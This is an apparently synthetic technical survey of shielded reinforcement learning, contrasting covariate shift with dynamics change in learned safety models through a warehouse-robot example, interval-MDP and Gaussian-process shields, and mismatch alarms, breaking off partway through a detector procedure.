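# Covariate shift and dynamics change in shielded reinforcement learning

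## Shields, learned models and the two ways a model stops fitting

In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions change the state of its environment and earn numerical rewards, and over many attempts the agent learns which actions earn the most. Some of those attempts will be dangerous, so shielded reinforcement learning adds a separate filter, the shield, which blocks actions that are too risky during training and use. The shield needs a model to predict what an action leads to, and engineers increasingly estimate that model from recorded experience. Such a model can stop fitting in two ways. The agent may change its behaviour and reach situations that the records barely cover (covariate shift), or the environment may begin to respond differently to the same actions (dynamics change). Researchers disagree about whether a shield needs to tell these apart. Some build enough uncertainty into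 the shield to allow for either change, some have it raise a single alarm whenever predictions fail, and some run a separate test for each.

### The decision process and the shield

The standard description of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and a transition law P(s'|s,a). This law gives the probability that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning is a search for a policy with high expected reward. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write the probability of a run as the probability of the first state multiplied, at every step, by the policy's probability of the action and the transition law's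 probability of the next state. Adding up over all runs gives the visitation distribution, which is how often the agent encounters each state-action pair under a given policy.

A safety property states that something bad never happens. In the simplest case it is a list of forbidden states. Many real rules concern order and timing, and engineers express these in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually". In *RECREG*, a shielding framework, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) tried one such rule on the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers. The rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The picture on the screen is not enough to tell whether the submarine has broken this rule, because that depends on how long ago the diver came aboard. The usual solution is to run a small automaton alongside the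 game to count the steps (with 31 states for this rule) and to treat the game state and the automaton state together as one enlarged state. Breaking the rule then means reaching an unsafe enlarged state.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the agent choose first and then replaces an unsafe choice. Both define an action's risk as the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps after taking it, and permit the action if its risk is at or below a threshold. They compute risk backwards from the last step. The risk of an action is the average, over possible next states, of the lowest risk available from there with one step fewer to go. If no action passes, the shield needs a fallback.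 The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) then permits any action whose risk is within a small margin of the lowest.

A shield that limits the risk of each action can still allow a higher risk over a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states in which one action is harmless, the other fails with probability 0.1, and the limit is 0.1 over four steps. The shield permits the risky action at the first step because the agent could take the harmless one from then on. It permits the risky action at each of the next three steps for the same reason. A policy that takes the risk every time fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 0.34. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by dividing a total risk budget among the steps, although they find that an even division is usually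 too cautious.

Shields can help an agent learn as well as restrain it. Könighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone in wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course, with a shield that looked 20 steps ahead. Lower risk thresholds led to fewer crashes. Drones with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 also learned faster and earned more reward than drones with no shield or with zero tolerance for risk. These results depend on the shield having a correct model of the wind. The researchers stress that a shield's guarantees are relative to its model, so it cannot block a hazard the model leaves out.

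### Where the model comes from

Engineers wrote the models for the first shields by hand. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, classical shields used a deliberately pessimistic model of the environment, which limited them to well-understood settings or simple rules. Shields with risk thresholds were less pessimistic but needed the actual transition probabilities, which are unknown in most applications of reinforcement learning.

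Brorholt and colleagues estimate the model while the agent learns, because an agent that collected the data before the shield was built would be unprotected. Their program counts every observed combination of state, action and next state, turns the counts into probabilities, recomputes the shield and continues learning. They assume that engineers know which transitions are possible (though not how likely each one is) and that the environment doesn't change. Where there are too many states to count, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a neural network to predict what comes next and estimates risk by simulating many short futures with it.

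The simplest learned model uses observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. Other shields use a range of possible probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a shield of this kind with one built on single best estimates.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a warehouse robot carries goods between two halls, either by the main aisle or by a shortcut. At the entrance to each route it can "cross fast" or creep across slowly without risk. The unsafe event is a slip. The shield permits an action whose slip probability, according to the learned model, is at most 0.10. Its records of fast crossings look like this:

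| Route | Recorded crossings | Slips | Estimated slip rate | True slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 2,000 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Shortcut | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The shortcut has always been dangerous. At its true slip rate of 0.30, the probability of eight clean crossings is 0.7⁸, or about 0.06, so the record was lucky but not extraordinary. The shield permits fast crossings on both routes, which is correct for the aisle but wrong for the shortcut.

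A little statistical smoothing may not fix this. One of the estimators that Brorholt and colleagues use adds a prior weight to every possible outcome, so that none gets an estimate of zero. With a weight of 2, the estimated slip rate on the shortcut is 1/10, exactly at the threshold, and the shield still lets the robot through. With a weight of 3, the estimate is 2/12, about 0.17, and the shield blocks the robot. With only eight crossings on record, the choice of weight determines whether the robot can take the shortcut. The rest of the example uses the unsmoothed frequencies.

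Two things can now go wrong. In the first case, the policy learns that the shortcut saves time and starts to send 30% of crossings through it, while the floors stay the same. In the second case, the policy stays the same, but someone polishes the aisle floor and the slip rate there rises from 0.02 to 0.20.

### Covariate shift and dynamics change

The two cases correspond to two factors in a single formula. Let d(s,a) be the share of steps on which the policy meets the pair (s,a). The probability that a randomly chosen step consists of state s, action a and next state s' is then

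d(s,a) × P(s'|s,a).

In a covariate shift, the first factor, the visitation distribution, changes while the second, the transition law, stays fixed. In a dynamics change, the transition law changes for at least some state-action pairs. Case one is a pure covariate shift, caused by a change of policy, and case two is a dynamics change. Either can produce mismatch, which is any disagreement between the learned model and observed transitions, whatever its cause. In both cases, the robot slips more often than the model predicts.

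A changed law will usually alter the visitation distribution too, because where the agent goes next depends on how the environment responds. If slipping robots slid into a side corridor, for example, polishing the aisle would also send more robots there. But a new policy does not by itself change the law. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* when they classify a policy's move into poorly recorded actions as a data coverage problem, which is not direct evidence that the dynamics have shifted.

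The terms come from prediction problems, where a program learns to predict an output from an input. *Considering the Environment*, a textbook chapter on shifting data, uses "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and output intact, and "concept shift" for a change in that relation. For a shield's model, the input is the state-action pair and the output is the next state. In reinforcement learning, *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "state-based" from "environment-based" out-of-distribution execution, in which a trained policy runs in conditions its training did not represent. In work on shielding, *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) concerns transition laws that depend on a parameter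 the agent cannot see. "Endogenous shift" is a looser term for any change that the learner's own decisions cause.

| Other name | Meaning | Nearest term here |
|---|---|---|
| State-based out-of-distribution execution | The agent reaches states with too little training experience, or states whose outcomes are highly random | Covariate shift, plus some well-recorded but noisy states |
| Environment-based out-of-distribution execution | The transition or reward function differs from the one in training | Dynamics change, plus changes in reward |
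| Concept shift | The relation between input and output changes | Dynamics change |
| Dynamics shift | The transition law changes, for instance through a hidden parameter | Dynamics change |
| Endogenous shift | The learner's own decisions cause the change | Usually covariate shift |

The last row says "usually" because an agent can also cause a concept shift or a dynamics change. The textbook chapter gives the example of a lender who notices that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay, and who starts lending on that basis. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment. The lender caused this change, but it is a concept shift because the relation between shoes and repayment changed. Similarly, if the robot's own wheels had polished the aisle, the change would be endogenous and still a dynamics change.

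Prashant and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as randomness in a learner's conclusions that comes from a lack of data, and aleatoric uncertainty as randomness inherent in the environment, which no amount of data removes. The aisle's 2% slip rate is aleatoric. After 2,000 crossings, the engineers know the rate well but still cannot predict which crossing will end in a slip. Uncertainty about the shortcut is largely epistemic, since another few hundred crossings would settle its slip rate. Case one moves traffic to the shortcut, where epistemic uncertainty is high, so a count of past visits gives some warning. Case two changes the slip rate in the aisle, where epistemic uncertainty is low. The standard error of the aisle estimate is about 0.003, but the new slip rate is 0.18 higher than the old one. The standard error measures uncertainty about the floor as it was when the robot recorded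 the crossings, and those records contain no sign of the polish.

### How model error becomes error in predicted risk

The effect of a model's errors depends on how large they are and how often the policy encounters them. The simulation lemma, a standard result, combines these two factors.

Fix a policy, meaning the actions as the agent finally executes them, shield included. Let v be the true probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps, and let v̂ be the probability that the learned model P̂ predicts. Measure the model's error at a pair (s,a) by the total-variation distance,

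TV(s,a) = ½ Σ |P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)|, summed over next states s'.

This equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two laws assign to any set of next states. For a crossing with two outcomes, slip or no slip, it is just the difference between the true and the estimated slip rate. Finally, let d_t(s,a) be the probability that the policy meets (s,a) at step t under the true law. Then

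|v − v̂| ≤ Σ d_t(s,a) × TV(s,a), summed over all pairs (s,a) and over the steps t = 1, …, H.

The error in the predicted violation probability is at most the distance between the model and the true transition law, averaged over the policy's visitation distribution at each step and summed over the steps.

The proof swaps the model for the true law one step at a time. Imagine a series of processes, numbered 0 to H, in which process k follows the true law for its first k steps and the model from then on. Count an unsafe state as one that the process never leaves. Process 0 follows the model throughout and so has violation probability v̂; process H follows the true law throughout and has v. Now compare process k − 1 with process k. Both follow the true law up to step k, so both meet the pair (s,a) there with probability d_k(s,a). One then draws the next state from P̂ and the other from P, and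 after that draw both follow the model. Let u(s') be the model's probability of a violation from s' onwards. The two processes' violation probabilities differ by the average, over the pairs (s,a), of

Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)] × u(s'), summed over next states s'.

Because u(s') lies between 0 and 1, the size of this sum cannot exceed TV(s,a). Adding up the H differences gives the bound.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves the same inequality for expected rewards between 0 and 1, but with visitation under the model. Swapping the two laws gives the form above. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) has a version for partly hidden states that uses visitation under the true law directly.

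Covariate shift changes the weights d_t in this sum, while dynamics change alters the TV distances and often the weights too. The numbers below are for a single fast crossing by the robot.

| | Before | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of crossings by the shortcut | 0.004 | 0.30 | 0.004 |
| Model's distance from the truth, aisle | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Model's distance from the truth, shortcut | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
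| Predicted slip probability | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| True slip probability | 0.021 | 0.104 | 0.200 |
| Gap | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.180 |

The model's error on the shortcut was 0.30 both before and after the shift, but it hardly mattered while only 8 of 2,008 crossings went that way. In case one, the predicted slip rate fell from 0.020 to 0.014 while the true rate grew fivefold.

The data are evidence about a new policy only as far as they cover it. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a visitation-weighted bound for discounted rewards and notes that a small average error in the data carries over to a new policy if the ratio of the policy's visitation to the data's is bounded. In case one, that ratio reaches 0.30/0.004, or about 75, on the shortcut. The model's average error over the recorded crossings is about 0.0012,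 and multiplying it by 75 gives 0.09, the whole gap. In case two, the ratio is 1 on both routes, so coverage is as good as it could be. The gap is nevertheless twice as large, because Jiang's argument applies to error measured against the transition law still in force.

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions, and its errors can compound when the training data covers too few states. Levine and colleagues review a result in which an imitator with error rate ε on the expert's states may make on the order of H²ε mistakes over H steps, because one mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states where it makes more. If the imitator can also collect correct actions for the states it visits itself, this falls to the order of Hε.

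A stricter approach is to bound the model's error at every pair, so that the weights no longer matter. Goodall and Belardinelli require the distance to be at most ε'/H everywhere, which keeps the total over H steps below ε'. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) sets a similar condition using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Bounds of this kind hold under any policy as long as the transition law does not change. However, Goodall and Belardinelli need far more visits to every pair than the eight crossings of the shortcut, and the number grows with the square of H/ε', so doubling the horizon quadruples it.

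Bounds of this family can also be very loose. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the classic discounted version soon counts more than 100% of the probability as misplaced, which is impossible. Suppose the robot in case one makes up to ten crossings and stops at the first slip. The true chance of a slip during the run is 0.67 and the predicted chance is 0.13, a gap of 0.54. The visitation-weighted bound gives 0.58, because it puts no weight on crossings after a slip, which never happen. The worst-case version multiplies ten steps by the largest distance, 0.30, and gives 3, which is uninformative because a gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.

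Under covariate shift, the weights also tend to drift towards the model's errors, which the bound does not show. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that a strong optimiser training inside a learned simulator will find and exploit its inaccuracies, so a model with 99% average accuracy can still fail on one transition that the policy learns to repeat. They propose training the simulator against the policy that exposes its largest error in predicted reward. The warehouse robot learns on real floors, so its case is milder, but the shield adds a selection effect. A single slip in those eight crossings would have put the estimate at 0.125, and the shield would have closed the shortcut. In a warehouse with a hundred such shortcuts, each with a true slip rate of 0.30 and eight crossings on record, the shield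 would leave about six open on average, all with no recorded slips, and a policy rewarded for speed would send traffic through them.

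## The case for building uncertainty into the shield

In case one, the shield estimates the shortcut's slip rate from eight crossings and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. A more cautious shield would use the highest slip rate that is plausible after so few crossings. It would close the shortcut from the start and keep it closed after the policy learned that the shortcut saves time. Some would therefore argue that a shield doesn't need a separate detector for covariate shift. If it already blocks risky actions wherever data are thin, a policy that drifts into states with little data can't take an unsafe action there.

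### From counts to a blocking rule

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build such a shield from a fixed set of recorded runs. Their model is an interval MDP, which gives each transition probability as a range instead of a single number.

The construction starts with counts. For each state-action pair, let N be the number of times it occurs in the records, and let p̂ be the share of those occurrences that led to a particular next state. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives an interval p̂ ± η with half-width

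η = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

Here δ is the largest acceptable probability that the interval misses the true value. The half-width is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many observations. With δ = 0.001, the results for the robot's two routes are as follows.

| Route | Crossings | Estimated slip rate | Half-width | Upper bound | Point-estimate shield | Interval shield |
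|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.064 | Permits | Permits |
| Shortcut | 8 | 0 | 0.689 | 0.69 | Permits | Blocks |

The next step is to find the worst case that the intervals allow. For a crossing with two outcomes, this is the upper end of the slip interval. With more outcomes, the calculation takes more care because the probabilities must add up to 1 and cannot all be at their upper ends. For example, an action might lead to an unsafe state with probability between 0.01 and 0.10, to a precarious state (from which the risk is 0.5) with probability between 0.10 and 0.30, and to a harmless state with probability between 0.60 and 0.90. The lower ends add up to 0.71. To find the worst case, we assign the remaining 0.29 to the most dangerous outcomes first. Adding 0.09 brings the unsafe state to its upper end of 0.10, and adding the other 0.20 brings the precarious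 state to 0.30. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Over longer horizons, the shield works backwards from the last step as an ordinary shield does, but at every step it uses this worst case instead of the average. It permits an action if the worst-case risk is within the threshold, so it allows the aisle (0.064) and blocks the shortcut (0.69).

This also removes the selection effect in the warehouse with a hundred dangerous shortcuts. After eight crossings, even a shortcut with a clean record has an upper bound of 0.69, so the interval shield closes all hundred instead of leaving about six open.

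### Why a new policy does not break the guarantee

Each interval has a chance of at most δ of missing the true probability, and by the union bound, the chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of these chances. The robot's two fast crossings have four transitions in total, slip or no slip on each route, so all four intervals hold with probability at least 0.996. A large model needs a smaller δ for each transition, but this widens the intervals only slightly because their width depends on δ through a logarithm. With a million transitions and an overall error probability of 0.1, δ would be one in ten million. The aisle's upper bound would rise only to 0.085, and the robot could still cross fast.

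Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 minus the overall error, every action their shield permits has a true risk within the threshold, in every state. This guarantee holds regardless of which states the policy visits or how often. It can fail only if the recorded data yield intervals that do not contain the true transition law, and a policy that searches hard among the permitted actions cannot make that more likely.

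The Markov property makes this possible, since the robot's reasons for making a fast crossing don't affect the outcome. The eight old crossings are therefore as good evidence about the shortcut under the new policy as they were under the old one. There are too few of them, but the width of the interval already accounts for that.

The theorem assumes that engineers know the transition graph (which transitions are possible) and which states are unsafe, and that at least one action passes the test in every state. The guarantee applies to each action separately, so a whole run can still exceed the threshold, as in the earlier four-step chain.

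*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* closes that last gap with a violation budget, which records how much risk the agent may still take. An unsafe state counts as a budget of 1, and the worst-case average budget after an action must not exceed the budget before it. In the four-step chain, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1 and may take the risky action at once, which fails with probability 0.1. If v is the budget left after surviving, the rule requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.1, so v must be 0. The agent must then take the harmless action for the rest of the run, which keeps the run's total risk at 0.1 as intended.

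If the intervals contain the true law, every policy that obeys the shield is guaranteed to keep the probability of breaking the safety rule over a whole run below the chosen limit. The paper also proves that the shield is not needlessly strict. Under some further conditions, any policy that is safe for every law within the intervals has a permitted counterpart that earns nearly as much reward.

The paper computes its intervals with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution and gives tighter bounds than Hoeffding's inequality when events are rare. At the same δ, it lowers the shortcut's upper bound from 0.69 to 0.61. The difference grows with more data. A shortcut with no recorded slips would need 381 crossings to pass the 0.10 threshold under Hoeffding, but only 73 under Clopper–Pearson.

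Neither method can show that a transition is impossible, however often it fails to occur, so shields of this kind usually assume a known transition graph. *Robust Shielding* instead assumes that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. If the lower bounds for the next states seen so far add up to more than 1 minus that minimum, any unseen next state would have less than the minimum probability, so there can't be one. Eight crossings of the shortcut without a slip give a lower bound of only 0.39 for "no slip", which does little to rule out a slip.

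The experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* agree with the theory. They compare interval shields with a best-estimate shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and the maze game Pacman. The best-estimate shield frequently missed the required safety probability at small and moderate sample sizes, while the interval shields met it. The drawback of the interval shields was their caution. In one Pacman version, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes per training run, averaged over three runs. That is enough to expose a bad shield but not to confirm a probability precisely, so the exact safety level depends on the proof.

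Galesloot and colleagues ran each of their experiments 1,000 times on four benchmarks, training policies on data collected by an existing policy. In Pacman, which has about 118,000 states, the worst ten shielded runs had a higher average score than the full set of unshielded runs, at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses an icy grid with holes, the shielded policies almost never received the negative scores that indicate falls. With little data, however, they avoided the holes by never reaching the goal.

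### When the agent has to gather its own data

These guarantees take the data as given. Galesloot and colleagues start from existing records, and *Robust Shielding* samples every state-action pair in a simulator, where a slip does no damage. A robot that learns on real floors has to collect its data while the shield restricts its actions, which affects what it can learn.

Brorholt and colleagues studied this situation in five simulated environments, repeating each configuration 100 times. Their default shield updates its intervals every 1,000 episodes, using a rule with no finite-sample guarantee (one that holds for a stated amount of data). They also tried Hoeffding intervals, which sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. They compared the default shield with an unshielded agent that was penalised for unsafe behaviour, and with an "oracle" shield that used the true transition law.

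The shield helped most where risky behavior earned high rewards. In the "crossroads" environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that may send it into an unsafe state at any of 100 steps. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and in none with one. In "gravity", where an agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, 3.9% with the adaptive shield, and 4.5% with the oracle. However, the agent's average reward was 8.27 with the adaptive shield, compared with 19.86 with the oracle. In the other three environments, final policies with the default shield were unsafe in 3.6% to 8.3% of episodes.

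Intervals cannot make up for too short a lookahead. When Brorholt and colleagues shortened the lookahead in crossroads from 100 steps to 75 or fewer, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, exactly as often as without a shield. Risk builds up over the whole length of the tempting road, and the shorter calculation stopped before enough had accumulated.

In the aircraft environment, where the agent must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random, the cautious interval shields did not produce the safest policies. The default shield led to a slightly higher reward than the oracle by allowing slightly riskier flying. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and visits it often, which narrows the intervals there. Other routes keep wide intervals and look more dangerous, even if they are safer. Usually no action in this environment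 passed the threshold, so the shield fell back to permitting only actions close to the lowest worst-case risk.

The same thing could happen in the warehouse if the robot couldn't creep, because caution about unfamiliar actions makes an agent safer only if a familiar action is safe. Suppose the aisle had always had a slip rate of 0.15, with 2,000 crossings on record, and a third route was completely dry but had only 20 crossings. The upper bound would be about 0.19 for the aisle and 0.44 for the dry route. Neither would pass, so the fallback would send the robot down the aisle, where it slips 15% of the time.

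The shield's update frequency also mattered. In the aircraft environment, 12.9% of episodes were unsafe when the shield updated every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% when it updated every 2,000. This fits the explanation above, since an early update can tie the agent to its first route before it has tried many others. The pattern reversed in the gravity environment, where updating every 250 episodes led to no unsafe episodes but a negative reward, and updating every 2,000 led to 8.2% unsafe episodes but a much higher reward.

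Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that the shield cannot distinguish actions shown to be risky by good evidence from actions with too little data, so it blocks both. For example, with eight clean crossings of the robot's shortcut on record, the upper bound on the slip rate is 0.69 whether the true rate is 0.30 or zero. If the shortcut were perfectly dry, the robot would need 381 clean fast crossings to prove it under Hoeffding's inequality, but the shield permits none of them, and slow crossings provide no information about the slip rate at speed.

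One solution is an optimistic shield, which permits an action if the lower end of its risk interval is within the threshold. The lower end for the shortcut is 0, so an optimistic shield would permit it, and case one would proceed as before. Brorholt and colleagues instead make an exception for exploration. On 5% of steps, their agent picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When they removed this exception in the antlion environment (where an ant must walk around a predator) and in the gravity environment, the agent missed more promising routes. But with the exception, the shield does not fully protect the agent during training. The exception makes most sense where engineers can tolerate an occasional accident, or can collect the missing data in a simulator or under supervision.

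Under covariate shift, doing without a detector reduces reward and slows learning. A detector that only flagged when the policy had reached unfamiliar states would not solve this, because someone would still have to decide whether to let the robot try the shortcut.

### Continuous states and neural models

A robot that measures its position and speed as real numbers hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so counting visits no longer works. It needs a model that can apply what it learned at one point to points nearby. A Gaussian process does this with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. For any new input, it gives a predicted mean and a variance:

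mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k** − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

K contains the similarities between all pairs of recorded inputs, k* contains the similarities between the new input and the recorded ones, and k** is the new input's similarity to itself. σ² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix, and y lists the recorded outcomes. The prediction's variance is small near many data points and rises to its maximum, k**, far from all data, where k* is close to zero. This variance therefore serves the same purpose as the half-width of an interval, making the shield more cautious when the policy moves into unfamiliar states.

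Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, turn such a model into an interval MDP. They divide the continuous space into cells and treat each cell as a state. The probability interval for each transition must cover the model's possible error, random disturbances and the system's unknown position within the cell. The resulting guarantee applies to the continuous system, which they contrast with earlier shields that built a finite MDP from observations and could guarantee safety only within that MDP. The proof assumes that the unknown dynamics are one fixed function, that engineers know a limit on how irregular it is, and that disturbances are bounded. They tested the method on several nonlinear systems, including a realistic six-dimensional spacecraft simulation.

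Dividing space into cells takes much more computation as the number of dimensions grows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids this by checking one action at a time. It assumes that engineers already have a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. Before the agent acts, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took its chosen action once and the backup controller then took over. The prediction is a series of ellipsoids, one for each future step, that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield permits the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies inside the backup region. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

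The probability that the resulting policy stays safe has a provable lower bound, provided that the Gaussian process is well calibrated (its errors stay in proportion to its predicted uncertainty) and its predictions are close enough to a normal distribution. In ten control tasks, with five runs each, the shielded agent had no safety violations at the end of training, though some occurred early on, before the model was calibrated. In the hardest task, a simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the lack of violations at the end of training was due to the backup controller.

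For richer inputs such as images, shields usually simulate possible futures in a neural world model, which compresses what the agent sees into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that such shields generally lack finite-sample guarantees because they rely on simulated samples or learned internal states. In RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's shield has a statistical guarantee when they estimate the transition law from counts. The version built on DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system with a neural world model, has a guarantee only if the model is correctly calibrated.

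Covariate shift puts that condition in doubt. A neural network has no visit count for an unfamiliar scene and may represent it much like a familiar one. If it does, the simulated futures will look just as safe. Training does not force the network's predictions to become more uncertain away from the data, as the formula for a Gaussian process does. The argument against a covariate-shift detector is therefore strong for shields with valid intervals but much weaker for shields with neural world models. In the latter, a separate check for unfamiliar states could catch errors that the model's own predictions do not show.

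### Why the intervals miss a polished floor

In case two, the polish raises the aisle's slip rate to 0.20, about three times the shield's upper bound of 0.064, and the shield still permits fast crossings. Like the standard error, the bound describes only the old floor. The result would be the same at 95% or 99.9% confidence, because the confidence level accounts only for sampling error.

The Hoeffding half-width depends on N and δ but not on the outcomes of the crossings. It would be 0.044 after 2,000 crossings even if the robot had slipped every time. Clopper–Pearson intervals vary with the number of slips, but they also measure only sampling error under a single fixed law. In the Gaussian process, the recorded outcomes y likewise appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If all N observations were at one input, with k** = 1 and σ² = 1, the variance would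 be 1/(1 + N), or about 0.0005 after 2,000 observations, whatever their values.

This holds as long as the kernel's parameters stay fixed, but Goodall and Belardinelli fit the parameters of their Gaussian process, including the noise variance, to the data. If outcomes from before and after a change contradict each other, refitting may increase the noise variance to account for the conflict. A single noise variance applies to every input, so one polished aisle could make the shield more cautious throughout the warehouse.

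New data will eventually correct the estimate. If the shield adds each new crossing to the old records and recomputes the interval, a slip rate of 0.20 pushes the upper bound past 0.10 after about 605 more crossings, about 121 of which end in a slip. Over the same crossings, the half-width falls from 0.044 to 0.038, so the shield's estimate of its uncertainty shrinks while its model is wrong. The long record of safe crossings that made the shield reliable before the change slows the correction afterwards.

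An interval shield tolerates small changes in the law. The proof in *Robust Shielding* allows an imaginary opponent to choose a different law at every step, provided it stays within the intervals, so the guarantee would still hold if a floor's slip rate drifted from 0.02 to 0.06. This tolerance is a by-product of limited data, however. More data would narrow the intervals, making the shield less strict but also less tolerant of change. With 200,000 crossings and the same estimated slip rate, for example, the upper bound would be 0.024, and the same drift would fall outside the interval.

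Engineers could widen the intervals to allow for future changes. If they raised the upper bound in the aisle from 0.064 to 0.10, the shield would still permit fast crossings, and its guarantee would cover any slip rate up to the threshold. Covering the polished floor would require an upper bound of 0.20. The shield would then have to block fast crossings in the aisle from the first day, even though they are safe until someone polishes the floor.

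## The case for one alarm for every mismatch

After someone polishes the aisle floor, an interval shield needs hundreds of new crossings to correct its estimate. A faster safeguard would compare the model's predictions with what happens, and the simplest version is a single alarm for any mismatch. When the robot slips more often than the model predicts, it creeps instead of crossing fast. Engineers can work out later whether the floor or the robot's behaviour changed.

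The main argument for a single alarm is that the robot should creep whatever the cause of the mismatch, and diagnosis takes time. If the robot keeps crossing fast while a test gathers evidence, it may slip before the test finishes. Two separate tests would also have to share one allowance of false alarms, so each would need stronger evidence than a single alarm to go off. A single alarm can also catch problems that neither test was designed for, such as a worn wheel.

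An experiment supports this argument. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to keep a simulated pendulum upright. Their shield switches to a backup controller whenever it predicts that the pendulum will lean too far. They then made the pendulum 30% lighter without adjusting the agent or the shield. The backup controller took over on about 30% of steps, and all 100 test runs stayed stable, although nothing in the system had identified the new mass. The drawback was more frequent control, as the average time between decisions fell from 0.40 to 0.25 seconds.

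A single alarm works only if the fallback is safe whatever caused the mismatch. The backup controller, designed for the original mass, could also handle the lighter pendulum. The warehouse robot can creep safely on a polished floor, but perhaps not on spilled oil.

### One slip rate, two causes

The simplest alarm for the robot counts slips and ignores the route. Before anything changes, 0.4% of crossings use the shortcut and the overall slip rate is 0.021. In case one, 30% of crossings use it, and the rate becomes

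0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.104.

A milder floor polish than the one in case two would have the same effect. If the policy stays the same and the aisle's slip rate rises to about 0.103, the overall rate is

0.996 × 0.103 + 0.004 × 0.30 ≈ 0.104.

If the robot picks its route independently each time, these two situations produce slips with the same statistics. No alarm that uses only the sequence of slips can tell them apart, however long it runs.

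That isn't a problem if the alarm only has to trigger the fallback. Suppose it goes off when at least 7 of 100 crossings end in a slip. At the original slip rate of 0.021, it goes off by chance in about 0.5% of blocks of 100 crossings. At 0.104, it goes off in about 91% of blocks, whether the new policy or the mild polish caused the increase. In case two, where the aisle's slip rate is 0.20, almost every block triggers it.

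However, the alarm doesn't show which crossings to stop. In case one, fast crossings in the aisle are as safe as ever, so a robot that creeps everywhere loses time there for no benefit. Creeping also provides no evidence about slips at speed, so engineers have to diagnose the problem from records collected before the alarm. And the robot must slip seven times before the alarm goes off, while a detector that examines each transition in more detail might need fewer slips.

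### A detector for unusual transitions

Prashant and colleagues designed a detector for both unfamiliar states and changed dynamics. It monitors an agent with a fixed policy and scores every transition by how unusual the next state is, given the current one.

The scores come from conditional variational autoencoders, each made of two neural networks. The encoder compresses the next state into a short, slightly noisy code, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the next state from that code. Both networks also receive the current state. After training, the decoder reconstructs next states well if they often followed the current state in the training data, and less well otherwise. The reconstruction error, which is the mean squared difference between the real and reconstructed next states, should be high if the current state was rare in training or if a familiar state is followed by an unexpected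 one.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train five autoencoders, each with different random starting weights, on transitions from the training environment.
2. Run the agent for another M steps in the same environment, record all five errors at each step, and sort the resulting 5M errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a number δ between 0 and 1, and use the error at position δ × 5M in the sorted list as the threshold.
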